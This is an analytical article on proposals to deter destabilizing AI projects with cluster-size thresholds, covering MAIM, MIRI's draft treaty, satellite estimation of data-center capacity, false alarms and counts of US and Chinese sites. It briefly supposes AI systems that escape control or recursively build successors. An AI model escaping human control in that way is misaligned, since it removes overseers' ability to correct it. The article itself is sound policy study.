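# Commercial AI data centers and false alarms from cluster-size deterrence triggers

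## What a cluster-size trigger is and who has proposed one

A cluster-size trigger is a rule under which one state carries out a threatened response against another when a computing cluster exceeds a stated size, called the threshold. Strategists discuss such rules as a way to deter a state from using artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate its rivals, or from building an AI system that nobody can control. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, and the main proposals date from 2023 to 2026. American and Chinese companies are building very large clusters to serve ordinary customers, so a chatbot business may also exceed a threshold meant for a dangerous project.

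### Chips, clusters and what shows from outside

AI chips are processors built for the large volume of arithmetic that AI models require. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. An AI data center, or campus, is a building or group of nearby buildings that houses AI chips under one owner or operator, and it may hold one or more clusters. Analysts commonly measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Another measure is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling, in megawatts or gigawatts. Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers at the largest scale, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba.

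Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model, either to answer customers or to do the developer's own work. AI chips can do both, so a cluster's size limits how much work it can do but not which kind.

Governments are interested in hardware partly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to monitor. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that are easy to copy and share, while computing power is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training and running AI at large scale often takes thousands of specialized chips in one big data center that draws a lot of power. This makes the activity detectable, and computing power is also easy to measure and report. The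 paper is mainly about governance, where a government can require companies to disclose what they own. A foreign rival has no such authority and depends on espionage and what is visible from outside.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centers above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and because many already appear in public reports. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites of around 10,000 H100e, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Satellites help because they can record a site's heat as well as its buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground without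 great trouble.

### The parts of a deterrent threat

Deterrence means discouraging an action by attaching a penalty to it. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, describes its parts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The deterring state has an action it hopes to prevent, and it communicates a red line in advance and watches for the other side to cross it. It also makes a threat, which is a commitment to carry out a response if the line is crossed. The other side has to believe that the deterring state has both the means and the will to act. This belief is only part of a seven-item checklist that Abecassis takes from deterrence theory.

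His example is Taiwan, where the United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack. The implicit red line is the start of such an attack, and the threatened response includes military intervention and severe economic consequences.

A response can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the unwanted action more likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally to stall an invasion. Punishment leaves the offender worse off even if the action succeeds, as economic sanctions do. Sabotaging a single AI project is denial, while attacking unrelated targets in retaliation for the project is punishment, which strategists generally regard as more escalatory. Every deterrent threat also carries an implied assurance that a state that complies will be left alone, since it would otherwise gain nothing by holding back.

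In a cluster-size trigger, the unwanted action is a destabilizing AI project, meaning one that could give a single state dominance or escape control. The red line is the size threshold, and a flag occurs when a site is found above it, whatever the site's purpose. A company that builds a cluster above the threshold can therefore cross the red line without having a destabilizing project, whereas an army that begins a large-scale attack on Taiwan crosses the line by starting the unwanted action itself.

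### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

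Their argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that held it alone might quickly develop weapons against which its rivals had no defense, and might even undo their nuclear deterrents. A state that built it and lost control of it could bring disaster on everyone. Because rivals lose in both cases, they have strong reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has reason not to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would drift toward such threats without encouragement. They propose making the threats more orderly through communication between rivals, known steps of escalation and, eventually, verification.

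The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Unlike a retaliating state, which normally knows that an attack has taken place, a preempting state acts on an estimate of what its rival is doing. If the estimate is wrong, it attacks a rival that was doing something else.

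The threatened response is an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues start it with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally broader hostilities, which can reach assets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists some middle-rung actions: poisoning training data on the internet and interfering with a data center's power supply or with chip manufacturing. It also calls destroying data centers a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China. As Abecassis observes, a ladder gives the other side a chance to back down, and it suits a deterring state that does not know in advance whether its milder measures will work.

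In their deterrence proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to find ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use, and so lower the risk of attacks on data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They do not propose a size threshold, which could not make that distinction by itself.

Their red line is an activity they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks has described it as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and he expects it to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A recursion on that scale would presumably need a large cluster, but a large cluster can be used for other work, and a state that attributed a size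 trigger to MAIM would be misreading it.

### Threats tied to hardware

Two years before MAIM, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to proposing a hardware trigger. His 2023 essay in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an international moratorium and for shutting down all large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, other states should be willing to destroy the data center by airstrike. He did not say how big a "large" cluster is, so the essay sets no threshold.

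Abecassis's argument about hardware starts with a criticism of MAIM. He argues that recursion is a bad red line because it comes so late. A system that acceptably writes software is very close to one that a state could use to gain a decisive advantage, so a rival would have to notice the change and respond almost immediately. Progress toward recursion is also gradual. A state can advance in steps so small that none clearly justifies an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

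Moving the line back to the capabilities that make recursion possible helps less than one might hope, because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow after its main training ends. A foreign government has to judge these capabilities from a distance. MAIM's proposed answer is inspections, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections first to know when to carry out the threat.

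Abecassis concludes that deterrence should attach to something earlier and easier to observe, such as advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centers. This is the clearest argument in the literature for putting the red line at hardware, but he leaves it as a direction for further work and doesn't specify a number of chips or megawatts. He also changes which action is to be deterred. He wants to forestall advanced AI development altogether, and he accepts that the world would wait longer for some of its benefits. A company training its next commercial model on a giant cluster might be a proper target under that aim, but under MAIM it would be one only if the cluster hosted a recursion or something comparably destabilizing.

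Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has shown an interest in testing how destructive an attack would have to be. They allow for earlier red lines once states have verification in place. The disagreement matters for a size trigger because the main attraction of a number is its precision, and a state gives up little by omitting the number if ambiguity deters well enough.

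### The 16-chip line in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is a model treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work toward superintelligence. It defines any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100 equivalents as a "covered chip cluster". Governments would have 120 days to locate such clusters, place them in declared facilities and open them to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would. *Article II*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same threshold, with a footnote explaining that it is twice the limit described in the book as clearly safe.

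Under the draft, exceeding 16 H100e obliges an operator to declare the cluster and accept monitoring, but does not by itself justify force. A hyperscaler that did both could keep running existing AI services on hundreds of thousands of chips. The draft reserves force for cases with credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, which could include concealing a covered cluster. Even then, sanctions and other pressure come first, except in emergencies.

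The draft also limits the computation in a single training run, which is a different quantity from the size of a cluster. Cluster size is a rate, like the horsepower of an engine. Training computation is a total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. The two are linked by time:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

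Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and that they achieve half that peak. Sixteen H100s would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to a cluster of 100,000 H100e, which overstates its speed because chips in very large clusters lose some time waiting for one another.

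| Computation in one run | Rule in the draft above this level | Time on 16 H100e | Time on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

A cluster of 100,000 H100e could thus break the strictest limit in an afternoon, or it could run only inference for its whole working life. Satellite images can reveal a cluster's size, which indicates only how fast the developer could train a model. Training computation is better evidence of what the developer is making, but satellites can't measure it.

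### What governments have announced

No government appears to have announced a cluster-size trigger as of early December 2026. One may exist in secret, but a secret trigger cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The public proposals come from researchers and former officials.

The most prominent recent proposal is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who served in the Obama administration. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described it in September as a call for the United States to begin preparing for strikes on Chinese data centers. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, yet urges the government to plan for them and for preventive cyberattacks.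 The stated aim is to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. AGI is a level of capability, and Hendrycks and Khoja use it as their example of a threshold that has too little content to shape a rival's expectations.

American policy is still under review. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) explains that the force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role in advanced AI should be. For now, a size trigger is a design that a government might adopt, and its details are undecided. The MIRI agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its unanswered questions which activities could serve as red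 lines and how much computing power states would need to monitor.

### False alarms and misses

Any rule that infers purpose from size will sometimes be wrong. A false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged site that does not host a destabilizing AI project. A false negative, or miss, is a destabilizing AI project that the trigger does not flag. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold applies these terms to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In his hypothetical false alarm, which is close to the commercial case, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing program and wrongly conclude that it is surging toward superintelligence. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In his example of a miss, American spies overlook a powerful new model design until China has superintelligence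 and it is too late to respond.

False alarms can also arise when a state misjudges where a real danger is located. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state may consider firing missiles at that data center to keep its threat credible, at the risk of nuclear escalation.

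Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of deterrence in general but a weaker defense of a size trigger, because a government that sets the threshold decides which sites get flagged and so causes some of the errors itself. The most useful single measure of those errors is precision, the share of flagged sites that host a destabilizing AI project. If a threshold flags twenty sites and one of them hosts such a project, precision is 5 percent, and the owners of the other nineteen have been threatened only because their sites are large.

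A size trigger depends on whether any threshold can do better than that while commercial clusters keep growing. To find out, an analyst would first have to choose a unit of size, measure clusters from outside, and count the sites above each candidate threshold in the United States and in China. The analyst would then decide which of those sites are false alarms to calculate each threshold's precision, and use the pace of commercial building to estimate how long that precision would last. Only after that could the analyst judge whether a rival would believe the threat, how rivals and companies would change their behavior in response, and whether further evidence about a flagged site could remove enough of the false alarms.

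## Choosing a unit and measuring a cluster from outside

A state that announces a cluster-size trigger has to say what it will count. It cares about how many chips can work together on one job and how fast they calculate, but satellite images show only roofs, fans and electrical equipment. Analysts estimate computing capacity from these features through a series of conversions, each of which adds error.

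### Five candidate units

Two of the units measure electricity: IT power and total facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads. The research institute Epoch AI converts between them with a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness. Its *Methodology* gives a default ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers, such as Google, and 1.4 for other operators. A campus with 800 MW of IT power would therefore have 960 MW of facility power if Google ran it and 1,120 MW if a smaller company did, and only the second would exceed a threshold of 1 GW of facility power. Published figures mix the two units. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI's public dataset tracked facility power when it opened in November 2025, but its current rankings use IT power. Both units describe capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of that.

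Operations per second and H100e measure the same quantity on different scales. 100,000 H100e is about 2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets usually list the rate for "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip some of the numbers, which is double the rate for most work. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", the GB200, that contains two B200 processors, so a press report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 processors or 100,000.

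H100e also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points to memory capacity, software and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data). The Nvidia H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, counts as only 0.15 H100e. But it has unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference.

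The number of networked chips comes closest to the definition of a cluster, but it is the hardest to observe because the network runs inside the buildings.

| Unit | What it counts | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility power | Electrical capacity of the whole site | Substations, generators, permits |
| IT power | Electrical capacity for computing hardware | Cooling equipment, which indicates it indirectly |
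| Operations per second | Peak arithmetic at a stated precision | Nothing directly; an analyst needs IT power and the type of chip |
| H100e | The same, divided by the rate of one H100 | Nothing directly; an analyst needs IT power and the type of chip |
| Networked chips | Chips that can work on one job | Almost nothing without disclosure or espionage |

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch first has to find the site by following company announcements, news reports and social media, and it searches satellite images when it knows only the county. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out remain visible. Free, low-resolution images show when a company clears the land and puts up the roofs. Counting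 the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 cm.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch then calculates:

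IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

Permits are a separate source of evidence. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, though this is less and less true of the largest sites. Publication rules vary between countries and even between local governments, so an analyst may have no permits for a foreign site.

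When an owner discloses its chips, Epoch estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and adding 14 percent for other equipment. It trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it. Usually it has to estimate the number of chips from the power instead, assuming that the site holds whatever the company was buying about three months earlier. It then multiplies that number by the chips' peak speed to get the site's capacity in H100e. This last step depends on a guess about what is inside the building, which the cooling evidence does not inform.

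### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch reports that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 800 MW, the true value is therefore probably between roughly 570 and 1,120 MW, a range that includes a 1 GW threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the site has about a one in five chance of being above the threshold.

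A deterring state could allow for this by acting only on estimates well above its threshold. On the same assumption, it would need an estimate of 1,400 MW to be 90 percent sure that a site exceeded 1 GW, and an estimate below about 710 MW to be equally sure that it didn't. Estimates between those figures would be inconclusive. The largest known site in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1,246 MW and would be such a case if its owner had not disclosed its chips.

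Some evidence suggests that the cooling model is more accurate than this. In the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which partly explains the agreement. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

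Errors can be larger when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, implausibly high for a building that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard design is easy to underestimate because it has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Even at OpenAI's well-documented Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

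A government would have better satellites than Epoch, as well as intercepted communications and spies, but its estimates would be harder for others to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that even Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. Two governments could look at the same photograph and disagree about whether a site exceeded the threshold.

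### Where a cluster ends

An analyst also has to decide which buildings to add together. As a rule of thumb, Epoch groups buildings that have a common owner or operator and are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them, so its figures describe campuses rather than clusters.

The choice of unit matters at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which has AI buildings in two of its zones, West and South. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 81,000 H100e and projects 104,000 from about December 22, 2026, when another building in the West Zone should open. By the building-level estimates, the West Zone would then hold about 42,000 and the South Zone about 62,000. The campus as a whole would exceed a threshold of 100,000 H100e, but neither zone would exceed it alone. Satellite images do not show whether a network joins the two zones.

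Counting by campus can also understate a cluster's size. Epoch AI notes that developers have linked several campuses into one cluster, although this is uncommon and has not yet happened at the largest scale. Even a campus with a single network may divide its chips among many customers and jobs. A trigger based on single campuses would be easier to apply than one based on networked chips, but it would flag some groups of ordinary clusters and miss a large cluster spread across several campuses.

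### The revision at Zhangbei

The clearest example of conversion error is an Alibaba campus in Zhangbei, a county in Hebei province northwest of Beijing. Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity at about 130,000 H100e in a June 2026 table, but Epoch's page *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated on July 14, gives 32,000. A state using these estimates with a threshold of 100,000 H100e would have flagged the campus in June and cleared it in July.

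There was no visible sign that Alibaba had removed any chips. The latest high-resolution image on the July page dates from December 22, 2025, and the revision did not change the construction history. That history notes that snow had settled in the fan openings of some cooling units, which suggested that they were not yet running. For December 2025, an earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives 66,000 H100e at 85 MW, and the July page gives 16,000 H100e at the same power.

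Epoch changed its assumption about the chips. It now estimates that the campus runs H20s, and Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch's data in September, lists 213,211 of them. At 0.15 H100e each, they come to about 32,000 H100e. Epoch doesn't seem to have published a reason for the revision, but it derived most figures in the June table from the efficiency of the best-selling chips, so it had probably assumed a more powerful chip than Alibaba could easily buy.

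The revised figure for Zhangbei is far outside Epoch's stated margin of error. For sites other than the record holders, Epoch expected its June estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For Zhangbei, that meant a range of about 87,000 to 195,000 H100e, and the revised figure is well under half of the lower number.

Epoch AI made a similar correction in November for Huawei's campus in Wuhu. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch cut its estimate of the campus's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the chip mix, while its power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

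These cases favor a threshold in megawatts, since the power estimates hardly changed. But the computing a megawatt supports depends heavily on the chips. Epoch's figures imply about 190 H100e per megawatt at Zhangbei, 480 at Horinger and 1,240 at Abilene. At the lowest and highest of these ratios, a 100 MW threshold would catch a Chinese site with 19,000 H100e of older or restricted chips, but an American site only at 124,000 H100e. A threshold in H100e corrects for this only if the analyst knows which chips are inside, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to keep that secret.

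The lower figure for Zhangbei also isn't clearly the right one for every purpose. If ChinaTalk is right about the H20, the campus could do at least as much inference as one with 213,000 H100s. That matters for a threat meant to deter intelligence recursion, because a fleet of AI researchers would do a lot of inference.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long dispute over a numerical limit that each had to monitor from a distance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 barred both from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The number came out of political bargaining. A negotiator's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), says that the delegation left the figure to the two countries' leaders and expected it to be between 100 and 300 kilotons.

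Seismologists monitored the limit by recording the waves each explosion sent through the earth. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the job into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two steps were easy, but the third became "remarkably contentious". Similarly, finding a giant data center is much easier than determining its size.

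Random error caused part of the trouble. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described a factor-of-two uncertainty in estimates of Soviet yields. A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons could therefore appear to be anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. Even if the estimates were right on average, a country that tested exactly at the limit would appear to break it about half the time.

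The other part was bias, which arose because seismologists had learned to convert wave strength into yield largely from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failing to allow properly for such differences had led to overestimates and to incorrect claims that the Soviet Union was cheating.

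The Reagan administration had made such claims, calling several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty, and the Heritage paper treated the violations as fact. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that statistical studies of the whole series of Soviet tests had found a pattern consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Because the method's readings were known to vary and to run high, one high reading was weak evidence of cheating.

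Critics of seismology drew another lesson, that nobody should rely on distant instruments. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described the American alternative, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes it. They need the other side's permission to work at its test site.

The two governments began new talks in November 1987, and in August and September 1988 they carried out a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each conducted a nuclear test at its own site while the other's scientists measured the yield on site. Both sides could then check their distant seismometers against an explosion of known yield, and some specialists thought such calibration could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with opening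 the way to ratification on December 11, 1990, sixteen years after the treaty was signed. Disagreements within the American government caused much of the delay.

A cluster is easier to measure than an explosion in one respect, because it stays in place and an analyst can photograph it again. Repeating the measurement reduces random error but not bias, and a hundred pictures of the cooling units at Zhangbei would not have shown which chips they were cooling. The superpowers dealt with the bias in their measurements by letting each other's scientists in. They also had years to argue about it, because a suspicious reading led to a diplomatic protest. Under a cluster-size trigger, it could lead to sabotage.

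## Counting the American and Chinese sites above each threshold

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Applied to the estimated size of each site, a threshold of 100,000 H100e flags sites in both the United States and China, while a threshold of 1 million H100e flags only two, both American.

### Sites in operation

The table includes a site only if its estimated operating capacity exceeds the threshold, not counting capacity that is announced or under construction. Each campus appears once, under the country where it is located, regardless of who owns the chips.

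| Threshold | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | At least 40 | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| 100,000 H100e | At least 25 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| 1 million H100e | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 MW of IT power | At least 21 | At least 5 | At least 1 |
| 500 MW of IT power | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 GW of IT power | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for 1 million H100e and 1 GW are exact for the sites that Epoch AI tracks, because its rankings show only two sites above each threshold. The 500 MW figure is nearly as certain. In a slightly earlier Epoch ranking, the fifth-largest site by power had 473 MW, so the table could omit only a site that has passed 500 MW since then.

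The other rows are minimums, based on figures for about two-thirds of the 99 sites. These figures come from the site-by-site list Epoch AI published in June and from later records. For 16 of the 25 American sites above 100,000 H100e, the estimates still date from June. In the same list, Epoch AI projected that eight more American sites would reach about 100,000 H100e by December 1, which would bring the total to 33 if all opened on time.

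The American count at 100 MW also involves some inference. Published power estimates put nine sites above that threshold. Another twelve have at least 150,000 H100e each. Each of these would need more than 100 MW even if its chips were as efficient as those at Lake Mariner in New York State, which gets about 1,400 H100e per megawatt.

A threshold of 10,000 H100e would flag every site in the dataset once it opened, along with an unknown number of sites too small for Epoch to have looked for. In Globaia's September copy of the dataset, the smallest of the 86 sites had 11,470 H100e. It is part of a shared building in Atlanta where SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, keeps about 12,000 older chips.

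A threshold of 100,000 H100e begins to exclude some sites but still flags most of the large American companies. Google has seven of the 25 American sites above it, Meta six, Microsoft four, Amazon three and SpaceXAI two. Oracle and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Fluidstack have one each. That count depends somewhat on measurement error, because eleven American sites have estimates between 67,000 and 150,000 H100e. Seven of these are above the threshold and four are below.

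The two highest thresholds each flag two sites, and only Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, exceeds both. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, exceeds the computing threshold with 1.02 million H100e but has only 824 MW. An Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, exceeds the power threshold with 1,037 MW, but it gets less computing from each megawatt and has only 818,000 H100e. Abilene exceeds its threshold by 2 percent and New Carlisle by 4 percent, so raising either threshold slightly would leave only Colossus 2 above it.

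A government making the threat would look only at the other country's sites in the table. The United States would have one known Chinese site to consider at a 100,000 H100e threshold and five at a 100 MW threshold. China would have at least 25 American sites to consider at the first threshold and at least 21 at the second.

### The largest American sites

One company often owns the chips at a large American campus while another uses them. The table lists the six largest sites by estimated computing capacity.

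| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |
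| Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | Google | Below 473 MW | 637,000 H100e |

The ranking of sites can change within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had gained 300 MW and moved into first place. In Epoch AI's change log, Abilene's computing capacity doubled in less than a week, from 509,000 H100e before October 28 to 1,019,000 on November 1, partly because Epoch AI revised its estimate and partly because new buildings came into operation.

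Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of SpaceXAI's chips at that site: SpaceXAI itself, the Claude developer Anthropic, and the programming software maker Cursor. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) names Oracle as the Abilene site's owner and OpenAI as its user. A site's users can change without any construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis that SpaceXAI built, with 276,000 H100e and 340 MW.

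The 25 American sites have fewer users than owners. Google uses seven, Anthropic and Meta six each, and OpenAI five, including some they share with other companies. The remaining site, a CoreWeave campus in Denton, Texas, has no listed user. One developer can therefore account for several flags, and a project that a rival feared could be running on any of its developer's campuses or on several at once.

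### The five Chinese sites

Reports about Chinese data centers often conflate four quantities: the capacity a company has announced, the buildings it has finished, the part of those buildings with working power and cooling, and the part with chips installed. Only the last can run an AI model, and outsiders know the least about it.

One unconfirmed report describes a second phase that would bring Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to as many as 50 buildings. By August 2026, four buildings with dense cooling equipment looked complete, and Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that these four could support 286 MW of IT power. Another group of nearly identical buildings, in the campus's North Zone, had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips.

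Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and in another, colored ghosting around the fans indicated that they were turning. Epoch AI then reduced the capacity further to account for empty racks, based on a report that about 76 percent of racks in the area were occupied. That left 170 MW, enough for about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total.

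Cottier and Bye checked this estimate against Huawei's sales. Horinger would hold 11 percent of the about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, a share they consider plausible. Their 90 percent range for the campus still runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which includes the 100,000 threshold.

| Site | Owner of the chips | In operation | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 H100e, 221 MW | 388,000 H100e, 700 MW in late 2027 |
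| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 H100e, 170 MW | 141,000 H100e, 351 MW in early 2028 |
| Huawei Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | 53,000 H100e, 197 MW | 151,000 H100e, 453 MW |
| Envision Galaxy, Inner Mongolia | Not known | 48,000 H100e, 118 MW | 2 GW announced |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 H100e, 169 MW | No expansion projected |

The five sites together have about 337,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. The gap in power is smaller, at 875 MW against 1,246 MW, because their chips do less computing per megawatt. For the same reason, all five sites exceed 100 MW but only one exceeds 100,000 H100e.

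The only Chinese site above 100,000 H100e is a campus in the city of Ulanqab that belongs to the data center operator VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it passed the threshold in December 2025, when a fourth building went into operation. Nobody outside VNET saw the servers arrive, so Epoch assumed that VNET needed three months to equip each building after finishing its structure, and that the chips are Ascend 910Cs. If VNET took longer, or left as many racks empty as Huawei appears to have done at Horinger, the campus might hold fewer than 100,000 H100e. It might also hold more than the estimate by now, because the latest satellite image dates from May, when another building lacked only its roof.

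Epoch identifies the chips' owner as ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but this is speculative. Its records named VNET until October 30. The American government might therefore not know which company to ask about the site's purpose.

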